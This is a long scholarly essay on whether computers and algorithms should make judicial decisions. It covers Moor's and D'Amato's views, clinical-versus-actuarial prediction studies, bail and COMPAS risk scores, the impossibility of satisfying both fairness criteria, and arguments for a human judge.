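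D'Amato replied that if precedent froze, a legislature could reprogram the computer by passing a statute. A statute gives people warning, while a judge who changes a rule upsets the expectations of one of the parties. But his own example shows that an injured person could lose under an old rule before a legislature changed it. In 1965 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin heard the case of a passenger hurt in Nebraska in a crash involving only Wisconsin parties. The court overruled a long line of cases under which Nebraska law would have applied and the passenger would probably have received nothing. A computer fitted to those cases would presumably have ruled against the passenger. D'Amato wondered whether the court's decision had been fair to the insurer, which might have set its premiums by the old rule.

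In the end he recommended a partnership in which the computer would decide first, in procedural matters only, and a higher court could review any score between −0.05 and 0.05. When public policy was at stake, the computer would add a separate score that the reviewing court could treat as a suggestion.

This is a sensible proposal, but it departs from the stipulations. D'Amato supposed that the law settles every case, yet a regression returns a number even when it does not. A score of 0.06 means only that the new facts lie slightly closer to cases plaintiffs won than to cases they lost. He also said that computers have no bias unless someone programs it in, which is doubtful for a machine whose weights come from judges' past decisions.

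D'Amato's main objection was that Weizenbaum ignored costs. Most people could not afford a psychotherapist, so their choice was between a computer and nothing, and D'Amato saw "a touch of Marie Antoinette" in refusing them the computer. He recognized that this argument doesn't apply directly to courts, where the parties don't pay the judge. It does apply to delay and lawyers' fees. It is also hard to see why Weizenbaum would object to a computer deciding a question such as which state's law governs a car crash, since a judge hardly needs to have suffered to answer it well.

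### What Moor meant by deciding

James Moor's 1979 paper went further than the reviews by asking what evidence would show that a computer is fit to decide. Moor first separated two senses of "decide". In the narrow sense, it means just arriving at a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a trick. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating and weighing the options beforehand. Many people will say that computers decide only in the narrow sense, much as a tossed coin does.

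Moor's counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program. No known method guaranteed a win or a draw, and searching every line of play would have taken 10²¹ centuries. So the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial, a weighted sum whose terms represented configurations of pieces and squares. It played many games, some against itself, and adjusted the weights according to what had worked. It began as a poor player and eventually beat a champion. Moor considered this a clear case of deciding in the broad sense, since the computer worked out its options, evaluated them and selected one.

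He also argued that decisions need not be conscious, since drivers make complicated ones in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. He answered the objection that people merely use computers to decide by pointing out that Americans use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. Someone can have the ability to decide without the power to do so, and people can give a computer that power.

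None of this shows that the checkers program chooses in Weizenbaum's sense. It learns which positions are good for winning, but it never considers whether to win or to let a discouraged child win instead. Moor's broad sense covers evaluating means, and he dealt with ends separately.

### Competence and how to test it

Moor held that how well a computer can perform an intellectual task is an empirical question, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would match human beings. To keep the question simple, he excluded any computer that might count as a person. He found overconfidence on both sides. Dreyfus had claimed that further significant progress was extremely unlikely, while the researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in the visible future". Moor took the chemistry program Dendral as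 a sign that both claims were premature. It matched the best human experts at identifying the structure of certain families of molecules, but performed at a novice's level or worse in most other areas of chemistry.

He argued that the right kind of evidence depends on how clear the standards for the task are. When the standards are clear, people can score every decision as right or wrong. A bet on a horse wins or loses, for example, and a bettor who keeps winning doesn't need to explain why. Some decisions are hard to score because the standards are fuzzy. No record will show how many "correct" grades a professor gives, but a colleague can look at the reasons for each one. Most decisions fall between these extremes, and justifications matter more as the standards get fuzzier.

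Checkers has clear standards. As an example with fuzzy standards, Moor used MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It had over 200 rules, each stating some conditions and what to conclude or do if they were met. It prompted the doctor for test results, then for details such as allergies and kidney and liver function, and recommended a drug. The doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it answered from its rules. Experts sometimes disagree about the correct therapy, so MYCIN could not have a perfectly clear record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

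That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same experts would have accepted one another's recommendations. A score of 75% would be poor if colleagues approved 95% of each other's advice, and good if they approved 70%. The figure also measures acceptance in only one profession, and we can infer acceptability from acceptance only if the experts had good reasons for their judgments.

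Moor also counted a machine's internal operation as evidence of its competence, useful in practice but not essential, since we judge other people competent without inspecting their brains. He thought it unhelpful to ask whether a computer decides on the same basis as a person, because the answer depends on how that basis is described. Samuel's program, for example, resembled a human player in looking ahead but differed in using a polynomial. He added that if a computer ever does better than people, its basis for deciding will very likely be different from theirs.

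### Moor's charge against Weizenbaum

Moor applied this scheme to judges and psychiatrists. He argued that because both work under fuzzy standards, a computer in either role should be assessed by its justifications. He could imagine a computer supporting its rulings with detailed precedents or even "a superb philosophical theory of justice", until people thought it at least as competent as human experts. This might never happen, but it was possible in principle. Moor concluded that Weizenbaum had not shown that a computer's "bases" must *always* be unacceptable, whether the word meant its internal operation or its justifications.

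Weizenbaum had compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture and argued that their bases for deciding must be inappropriate. Moor answered that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat patients better than anyone in the society she visits, and a computer may be very good at treating bacterial infections even though it never has one. An informed outsider can have the ability to decide, even if there might be good reasons to deny that outsider the power to do so.

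This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that an outsider must make mistakes, but it is much less effective against the claim that a correct decision can still be unacceptable, because Weizenbaum had conceded competence for the sake of argument. The medical examples also help Moor more than they should. A patient with an infection wants to be rid of it and may not care whether the doctor has ever had one. But a defendant may want something from the judge besides a sentence of the right length, and Moor's test doesn't measure that.

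Moor's use of justifications raises another difficulty, because his test works best when the reasons offered describe how the decision was made. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules that had produced its advice, so a doctor who rejected the explanation had a reason to reject the advice. A judge who sentences on a hunch and writes the opinion afterwards gives reasons that did not produce the sentence, and a language model that writes justifications may do the same. Internal operation therefore matters more than Moor allowed.

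He wrote that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until somebody has rigorously tested the computer's competence. A company might announce that its computer had decided on a 20% layoff when the computer had only found the 20% of employees with the least seniority.

### Three maxims and one prohibition

Competence doesn't settle whether people *should* let a computer decide. Moor considered three general rules and rejected each of them.

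| Proposed rule: computers should never make decisions that... | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
| humans want to make | A computer diagnoses illness so much better than people that it saves many lives |
| humans can make more competently | The work is dangerous or crushingly dull, as in some factories or on long space flights |
| humans cannot override | Computers drive more safely than people, and accidents soar whenever people take over |

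He granted that the first rule has some appeal, since nobody wants a computer to decide which shoe to put on first. But the pleasure and freedom of deciding can be worth less than what a computer would save.

The driving example conflicts with Buchanan's advice that a competent manager should stay willing to override the program. Moor's case depends on the statistical assumption that people who override make things worse, which researchers can check for any particular system. This would be hard in sentencing, because no event shows that a judge was wrong to depart from the program's eighteen months in the way that a crash shows a driver was wrong to take over.

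In place of these rules, Moor proposed that people treat computer decisions instrumentally, asking in each situation whether a computer would better promote their values. This led him to his one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or the priorities among them. His examples were the promotion of life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth. By definition, we have no further goals by which to evaluate these. Since we want computers to work for our ends, he argued, we should not let them change those ends, for instance by promoting the welfare of computers at our expense. He thought that this still left many decisions open to computers, because people rarely change their basic goals.

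The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) disagrees, holding that nobody can keep values out of computer decisions. Moor's own example supports her view. A drug that is more likely to cure an infection may also be more likely to damage the kidneys, and a program that recommends one drug over another has in effect set how much added risk to the kidneys is acceptable for a better chance of a cure. The burglary program likewise has to balance two basic values, the householder's safety and mercy for a man with a sick child, and the sentence depends on which takes priority.

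Moor could reply that applying a priority is different from deciding it. If a legislature has ranked safety above mercy, a program that follows the ranking makes no basic decision about priorities. This reply works for the program with a written tariff, provided the legislature did settle the matter, but it is weaker for a fitted formula. No person chose the formula's weights, and it would be little comfort to learn that the computer didn't choose them either. His prohibition therefore seems right but much more demanding than he supposed. To obey it, people would have to find the priorities inside a system and decide whether to endorse them, and in public policy they would also have to settle who sets the weights.

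### Responsibility, and tasks to keep

Moor thought the real danger of dehumanization concerned responsibility. A computer that is not a person may cause an outcome, but it is not legally or morally responsible for it, and nobody can sue it. Kuipers had said much the same in 1976. Moor concluded that people have a continuing duty to ask how anyone knows that the computer is competent and why, given our values, it is better to use a computer than a person. He expected economic pressure to discourage people from asking. He also thought that computers could end up making decisions that people should make, or people making decisions that they should have left to computers.

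Arthur Kuflik developed this idea in *Computers in Control* (1999). He accepted that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or electronic. But he argued that they cannot reasonably give up responsibility for checking, at least occasionally, that the expert is still doing what they authorized, and for withdrawing its authority if it isn't. This fits Moor's cars fairly well. Even if a passenger can't take the wheel, a regulator can review the accident figures each year and take the cars off the road.

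Kuflik also considered tasks that people should do themselves even if a computer would do them more reliably, such as choosing a present for a friend. James Lenman's *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do* (2001) takes up the same theme. Moor counted the loss of such tasks as a loss of pleasure and freedom, which enough benefit could outweigh. His account leaves out what the recipient loses. If a program picks the present, she may get a better scarf, but not one her friend chose for her.

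If sentencing resembles choosing a present, Weizenbaum has a reason to keep computers out of it that doesn't depend on their being alien or incompetent. A community would have to punish offenders itself, because punishment expresses its own condemnation. But the comparison is imperfect, because a man who has his secretary choose a present spoils it, while citizens routinely leave sentencing to a judge without objection. They might still insist that the judge be one of them, but a defender of Weizenbaum would have to explain why that matters when a legislature of their fellow citizens has written the schedule of penalties.

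## Formulas against experts, and risk scores in criminal courts

Moor called a computer's competence an empirical question. Part of a judge's work is predicting what a person will do, and researchers have compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas since the 1920s. The formulas usually do at least as well. Psychologists call a prediction actuarial when it comes from a formula fitted to past cases, though some early formulas were cruder than that.

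### Psychiatrists against a tally

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of formulas with experts to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime and his age, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts, and Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes the results for two of them. When these two predicted success on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count.

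The second comparison matters more to a prisoner, because a forecast of failure keeps him in prison. About seven in ten of the men the first psychiatrist expected to fail did not. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful, while the tally had to produce a forecast for everyone.

Burgess's list included the nationality of the prisoner's father. That may have made the forecast more accurate, but few people would now accept it as a reason to keep someone in prison, and no test of accuracy would reveal the problem.

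Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered between 16 and 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Meehl cautioned that nobody knew how skilled some of the experts were, and that some formulas had been tested on the same people they were fitted to, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

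The experts usually had more information than the formulas used. In one study, a clerk forecast the grades of 162 new students from their school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors had both numbers, several further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. For men, the clerk's forecasts had a correlation of 0.45 with actual grades, against 0.35 for the counsellors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For women, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.69. The counsellors' extra information, including the interview, did not measurably improve their forecasts.

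Another study that Meehl reviewed is relevant to human sign-off, in which a machine recommends a decision and a person must approve it. Fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students. When they knew the formula's forecast before making their own, they tended to do worse than the formula alone, although this result was only borderline significant. Weak forecasters who used the formula did as well as good ones. Sign-off may therefore be more accurate than an unaided expert but less accurate than the formula alone.

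### How little the formula needs

Robyn Dawes showed that the formula does not even need to be a good one. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he put every predictor on a common scale, made sure that a higher value of each predicted a higher outcome, and added them up with equal weights, rather than fitting the weights to past cases as a regression does. The table gives the correlations between forecasts and outcomes in four of the studies he summarized.

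| Forecast | Average human judge | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dawes could score the admissions committee on only 23 of the 111 students. But the direction is the same in every row.

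There is a mathematical reason why adding works. If M standardized predictors have correlations r₁, r₂ and so on with the outcome, and an average correlation r̄ with one another, their sum has a correlation with the outcome of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄).

If four predictors each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another, their sum correlates 1.2/√6.4, or about 0.47, with the outcome. The sum predicts better than any one of them because their errors differ and partly cancel.

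Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they found. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features, and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. If judges are like these doctors, courts should rely on them to notice that a burglar has a sick child, but use a formula to estimate what that implies for his chance of reoffending.

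A court could not let a formula work out how much mercy a defendant deserves, as Dawes's own example from public policy makes clear. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and both sides in the dispute that followed called ballistics experts. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked the experts only to rate the bullets on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree how to weigh stopping power against injury, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that was better on both counts than the one in use. The city council accepted it. This was an impressive success for calculation, partly because everyone could gain from it. But Dawes mentions in a footnote that there were eight bullets for which no other bullet was at least as good on both counts and better on one. Choosing among those eight meant trading injuries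 against stopping power, and equal weighting was one way of making that trade.

Dawes also answered the complaint that formulas dehumanize. He had overheard a young woman protest that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. Dawes replied that they couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. He thought it unethical to trust a half-hour conversation over several years of grades without evidence that the conversation improved the choice. Meehl made a similar argument in 1986. He thought the feeling that an equation treats a person "like a white rat" was a shabby excuse for charging people more for a worse forecast.

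This is a good answer to someone who prefers interviews because they feel kinder, but it is less complete in a criminal court. Dawes spoke of clients, who deserve the best available treatment, and patients generally do want an accurate diagnosis. A defendant whom a formula correctly identifies as dangerous is jailed for longer as a result. Accuracy may be fair to him, but he doesn't benefit from it as a patient does, so he needs a different reason to accept it.

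### The meta-analysis

By 2000 there was much more evidence. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had already summarised the results of 136 studies, which contained 617 separate comparisons. The researchers took the median difference within each study and treated it as decisive if it was at least as large as the difference between a 50% and a 60% hit rate. By this standard, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the expert in 8, while the remaining 64 were effectively ties.

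The experts' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formula. The eight studies in which experts did better had no obvious feature in common, so a court could not expect human forecasters to excel in any particular specialism. Nearly half the studies were ties, however, so someone with a separate reason to prefer a human forecaster could often use one with little loss of accuracy, though it would usually be more expensive.

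All these studies required an outcome that researchers could check, such as a grade or a new arrest, so they cover tasks near what Moor called the clear end of the scale. There is no similar record of the sentences people deserved, so the count of 64 to 8 doesn't apply to sentencing as a whole.

### Variation between judges

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made a different case against unaided judgment, one that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If two judges give the same burglar very different sentences, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can say which.

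Their main evidence from the courts was an older study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges were unanimous on whether to impose prison in only three cases. The average prison term was seven years, and the sentences given by two judges chosen at random would differ by 3.8 years on average. The judges had all read the same files, so differences in the facts can't explain the gap.

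Kahneman and his coauthors split the variation into parts. Some judges are harsher than others across the board, which they call level noise. Judges also differ over particular kinds of case, so that one is hard on burglars and lenient with fraudsters, and this is pattern noise. The two combine as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

In the study of federal judges, each part was about 2.4 years and the total was about 3.4. The economist Mullainathan, citing *Noise*, says the same judge also treats cases differently from one day to the next.

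A written tariff or a fitted formula removes all of this, since it returns the same number for the same entries. Dawes described a study in which researchers fitted a formula to the past judgments of each of 29 clinical psychologists, and 26 of the formulas then diagnosed patients better than the psychologists they were based on. The formulas presumably did better because they applied each psychologist's policy without lapses. Dawes warned against reading too much wisdom into the policies, because formulas with random weights did about as well as long as each weight had the right sign.

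But consistency does not make sentences just. A program that gives every burglar eighteen months has no noise, yet it is unjust to most of them. Some pattern noise may also be useful disagreement, if one judge has noticed something about burglary that her colleagues have missed. The figures do show that defendants already face a kind of lottery. Weizenbaum compared computers to coin-flippers, but a defendant whose sentence could differ by several years depending on the judge might apply that comparison to the courts instead.

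### The bail study

Bail is the best place to test a formula in court because the decision depends on such an explicit forecast. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of roughly 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the study's main outcome was failure to appear, which is what "crime" means in its headline figures. The researchers trained a program to predict it from each defendant's age, charges and criminal history.

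Programs are hard to compare with judges because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge might have jailed a man because she saw something alarming that was not in the file, while a program might recommend releasing him. Comparing the program with judges on released defendants alone would then be misleading.

The researchers' solution relied on two facts: courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which made the judges' caseloads comparable, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The program picks the ten it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers count those ten as jailed. That leaves 80 released defendants, the same number as the strict judge released, and all their outcomes are known. If fewer of these 80 miss court than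 of the strict judge's 80, the program chose the extra ten to jail better than the strict judge did.

This method can only make a lenient judge stricter. To estimate what would happen if the program chose among all defendants, the researchers had to infer outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. They then checked how much hidden differences between the two groups could change the result. In one such simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

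These are estimates of what a program could achieve if courts followed it, and "up to" means they are upper limits. But even half the gain would be hard to dismiss. Anyone who insists on human judgment at this stage has to consider the people who, on this estimate, are in jail unnecessarily.

Kleinberg and colleagues raised the best objection to their own findings. A judge may care about things other than the outcome the program predicts, such as violence in particular or racial inequity. Her decision can then look like a bad forecast even though she forecast well and was also pursuing another aim. The researchers tested several such aims and still found gains, but tests like these cannot cover aims that nobody has thought to measure.

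Judges' own methods may also be simpler than the contrast between judgment and calculation suggests. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a study by Dhami and Ayton (2001), which found that a short decision tree using a few facts could accurately reproduce British bail decisions. This makes it less likely that the judges drew on a lifetime of experience in every case, though it doesn't prove they followed a tree, since a formula can reproduce decisions that were reached in another way. According to *Triage Score* (2026), judges in Utah made the first decision about release without holding a hearing or seeing the defendant. They logged into an online system and read the charges, a police affidavit and whatever criminal history they looked up.

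### COMPAS and Eric Loomis

Risk scores became a subject of wide public argument in 2016. COMPAS, sold by the company Northpointe, uses a questionnaire and defendants' criminal records to score their risk of committing new offences from one to ten. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

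Northpointe answered that its scores meant the same thing for both races. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, similar shares of black (63%) and white (59%) defendants went on to reoffend. Both sides had their figures right, but they were dividing by different totals. ProPublica calculated how many of the people who did not reoffend had been rated medium or high risk, while Northpointe calculated how many of the people with those ratings reoffended.

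That July, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, in a case arising from a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk, the judge mentioned this at sentencing, and Loomis received six years in prison. He argued that the score violated due process because Northpointe kept its method secret and because the score relied on data about groups and took his sex into account.

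He lost. The court noted that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, even if he couldn't see how the program weighed them, and it found that other factors supported his sentence. But it ruled that judges could not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They could consider it, but not as the decisive factor. Reports containing scores had to include warnings to judges that the method was secret and that studies had raised doubts about its treatment of minorities.

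This compromise is unstable. A judge who considers a score presumably lets it make some difference, and it is hard to see how it could affect a sentence except by changing its kind or length. The ruling works best as an instruction to use scores for choices such as the type of supervision, which is closer to what COMPAS was built for. Whether Loomis was owed an explanation of the score is a separate question about the duty to give reasons.

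### Why both kinds of fairness can't hold

An invented example shows what ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about. In group A, 50% of 1,000 people would reoffend, and in group B, 20% of 1,000 would. A program rates everyone high or low risk. Its ratings mean the same in both groups, since 60% of people rated high reoffend and 10% of those rated low do.

These numbers determine how many people get each rating. If x people in group A have a high rating, then 0.6x + 0.1(1,000 − x) must equal 500, so x is 800. For group B, the same sum must equal 200, so x is 200.

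| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | 800 (480 reoffend, 320 don't) | 200 (120 reoffend, 80 don't) |
| Low rating | 200 (20 reoffend, 180 don't) | 800 (80 reoffend, 720 don't) |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high rating | 320 of 500, or 64% | 80 of 800, or 10% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low rating | 20 of 500, or 4% | 80 of 200, or 40% |

Among people who would have stayed out of trouble, those in group A are more than six times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. The program has no bug, and this disparity can arise without anyone intending it.

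No adjustment can equalize the error rates while the ratings keep their meaning, which is that 60% of people rated high and 10% of people rated low will reoffend. In a group where a share p would reoffend, the share rated high must be (p − 0.1)/0.5. Four in ten of the people rated high won't reoffend, so the share of non-reoffenders who are rated high is 0.8(p − 0.1)/(1 − p). This share rises with p, so two groups with different values of p must have different error rates.

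If officials insist on equal error rates and apply group B's rates to group A, 50 of the 500 people in group A who wouldn't reoffend get a high rating, as do 300 of the 500 who would. Of the people rated high in group A, 86% would reoffend (300 of 350), compared with 60% in group B. Of those rated low, 31% would reoffend (200 of 650), compared with 10% in group B. A judge would then need to know a defendant's group to interpret the rating correctly, and using that information might be illegal.

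Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved general versions of this result. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the forecasts are perfect.

Somebody therefore has to choose between equal meaning and equal error rates. A person who wants equal meaning can argue that a court should treat people with the same risk alike, and that it fails to do so if a rating means different things for different groups. A person who wants equal error rates can point to the 320 people in group A who would have done nothing wrong, and argue that one community shouldn't suffer so many more of the mistakes. They can calculate the effects of each option, but the calculation can't settle which effects are worse. That may depend on what a high rating leads to. The 320 have little to complain about if it leads to a text message reminding them of their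 court date, but a great deal if it leads to a year in jail.

The choice of which outcome to predict comes before this one. Courts have no record of who reoffends, only of arrests and convictions. If the police watch group A more closely, part of the gap between 50% and 20% may come from policing. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the choice to predict at all, the choice of outcome and the choice of accuracy measure as "normative exercises". This seems right, and each is the kind of decision about priorities that Moor wanted people to keep for themselves.

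Human judges face the same conflict, so it is not a reason to prefer them. If a judge sorts defendants into risky and safe by intuition, either her error rates will differ between groups or her labels will imply different levels of risk for different groups, but there will be no table showing this. Calculation makes the conflict visible, which is an advantage if someone then acts on it.

### What judges do with scores

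The simulated gains in bail decisions depend on judges following the program. But American courts have mostly given judges a score and left them free to ignore it.

Researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores built from nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff gave the judge a printout if the last digit of the case number was even, which made the assignment effectively random. The printout included the scores and a recommendation. Judges also heard other information, sometimes including a prosecutor's details of the arrest. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), the scores had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

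A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compared three ways of deciding on cash bail: the judge alone, the judge with the scores, and the recommendation alone. The scores did not make judges more accurate, and the recommendation alone did worse than the judges. This result qualifies the findings of the bail study. A score based on nine facts is much simpler than a program trained on hundreds of thousands of cases, and the judges in Dane County knew things that the score did not include. Formulas are likely to beat experts in general, but a court still has to check the particular formula it is buying.

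The small effect on judges may partly reflect how researchers run such trials. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges whose behaviour responds to the experiment, and found that a trial's design can change the effect it measures. For example, a judge who sees scores in half her cases may start to assess risk the same way in the other half, and comparing the two halves will then understate the scores' effect.

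Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened to sentencing when Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. People with higher scores got longer sentences, and people with lower scores got shorter ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges used the scores less over time. Judges were also more lenient with young defendants, whose scores tended to be high.

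*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that marital status, employment and race also predicted departures from the scores in Virginia. Departures linked to marital status and employment favoured leniency, but those linked to race did not. Discretion therefore let in the offender's youth, a consideration many people would defend, but also race, which hardly anyone would. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes Stevenson and Doleac's remark that an algorithm designed to reduce bias in scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use".

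Whether overrides help depends on why judges make them. A judge who overrides because she wants to jail fewer people in general isn't claiming to have information the program lacks, so the fair comparison is with the program set to release the same number of defendants. If fewer of the defendants she releases get into trouble than of those the program would release, she has added information. *Man and machine* reports that some judges in a sample of 62 outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at picking out what mattered in the extra information. It also reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and that several recent studies found frequent overrides.

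*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* gives errors in the data and unusual facts about the case as the sensible reasons for keeping an override. If a clerk has entered someone else's convictions under the burglar's name, a judge should be able to ignore the result. Such cases ought to be fairly rare, though, so judges who override three recommendations in ten are probably also doing so for other reasons.

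If judges are free to depart from a score, much of the predicted gain may disappear. If the court makes them follow it, their signature no longer shows that they chose the sentence, so it no longer answers the objection that nobody did. A court could bind judges on some questions and leave them free on others, or ask them to give written reasons for departing, but it can't have the full benefit of the formula and full judicial discretion in the same decision.

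### From a forecast to a sentence

The leniency of Virginia's judges toward the young shows most clearly why better forecasts don't amount to better sentences. Youth raises the risk that someone will reoffend, but many people think it also reduces his blame. A 19-year-old burglar may therefore deserve a shorter sentence than a man of 40, even though he is more likely to break into another house when he gets out. His age raises his risk score, which favors a longer sentence, but a judge who understands the score perfectly well may still give him a shorter one because he is young. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that Stevenson and Doleac expected strict obedience to Virginia's scores to lower the probability of incarceration, slightly increase reoffending, and make sentences relatively longer for the young. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much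 a young offender's higher risk should add to his sentence.

A criminal sentence has several purposes, and a forecast helps with only some of them. Suppose a program correctly estimates that a burglar has a 30% chance of breaking into another home within two years. The estimate helps a judge protect householders, but it hardly helps the judge decide what the burglar deserves for this burglary, because he hasn't committed the next one. To turn that 30% into an eighteen-month sentence, the judge must also decide how much liberty a given amount of safety is worth and whether a court may imprison someone for what he might do, and data on past offenders can't settle either question.

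Bail in New York was a more favourable case for using a formula because the law had narrowed the judge's task to one forecast. Where lawmakers do that, and someone has tested the formula on local defendants, there is good reason to accept its forecast over a judge's hunch. Judges who disagree with the formula should be able to give a specific reason.

Most of this evidence doesn't refute Weizenbaum's position, because he never claimed that people forecast better. But if the bail study's estimates are even roughly right, refusing to use the program on principle means jailing some people who would otherwise have gone home and come back for trial, and they might reasonably ask what they gain from having a human decide.

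## Reasons, responsibility and the claim to a human judge

Since 2004, philosophers and lawyers have made at least five suggestions about what a defendant gains from a human judge besides a forecast. Each gives a more specific meaning to Weizenbaum's phrase about bases no human being should accept. To compare them, suppose that engineers improve the burglary program until it is more accurate than any judge and truthfully explains every sentence. If an argument fails against this improved program, it was about error or secrecy; otherwise, it may be about calculation or something else that programs lack.

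### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for objections to autonomous weapons that no improvement in the machines would remove. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), they thought most existing objections were contingent because those objections focused on shortcomings that engineers might fix.

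1. Anyone who decides whether a person lives or dies should act on the considerations that make the decision right.
2. To act on a consideration, one has to take it as a reason, which involves something like a belief about what counts in favour of the act.
3. The machines anyone expects to build have no such attitudes.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting them decide, even when they decide correctly.

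Two hypothetical cases support the first premise. In one, a racist enlists because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but he kills only legitimate targets in a just war. In the other, a sociopath obeys the laws of war but feels no moral obligation to do so. Most people would rather not send either man to war, even if a decent soldier would have fired the same shots.

The law also sometimes accepts one decision and rejects an identical one because the reasons behind them differ. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) points out that American courts can strike down an official act because the official acted on race, even if he could lawfully have done the same thing for another reason. But the racist official has a bad reason, whereas a program has none. The program is more like the sociopath, whom people may distrust mainly because they fear what he will do in cases the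 rules don't cover. Extensive testing of the program would reduce that fear.

One objection is that the people who deploy a machine have reasons, even if the machine has none. A legislature, for example, may adopt a sentencing program because it wants burglars with similar records to get similar sentences. Purves and colleagues would answer that an autonomous machine selects the particular person it harms. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that an ordinary landmine avoids, since only the more capable mine selects its victims. They add that this mine could still be better overall if its other benefits were enough to outweigh the objection.

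This makes their position consistent but much weaker than Weizenbaum's. A court could agree that a program's lack of reasons counts against it and still use the program to release people who would return for trial. A short reply, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, disputes the argument even where machines decide as well as people.

Purves and colleagues also argued that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules. That objection is stronger against a written tariff than against a language model. Their third premise was easier to accept in 2015, because the machines they had in mind were narrow and could not diagnose an illness or pass for a person in conversation. Philosophers who think a language model has belief-like attitudes would now reject that premise, though a model's ability to write about reasons doesn't show that it acts on them.

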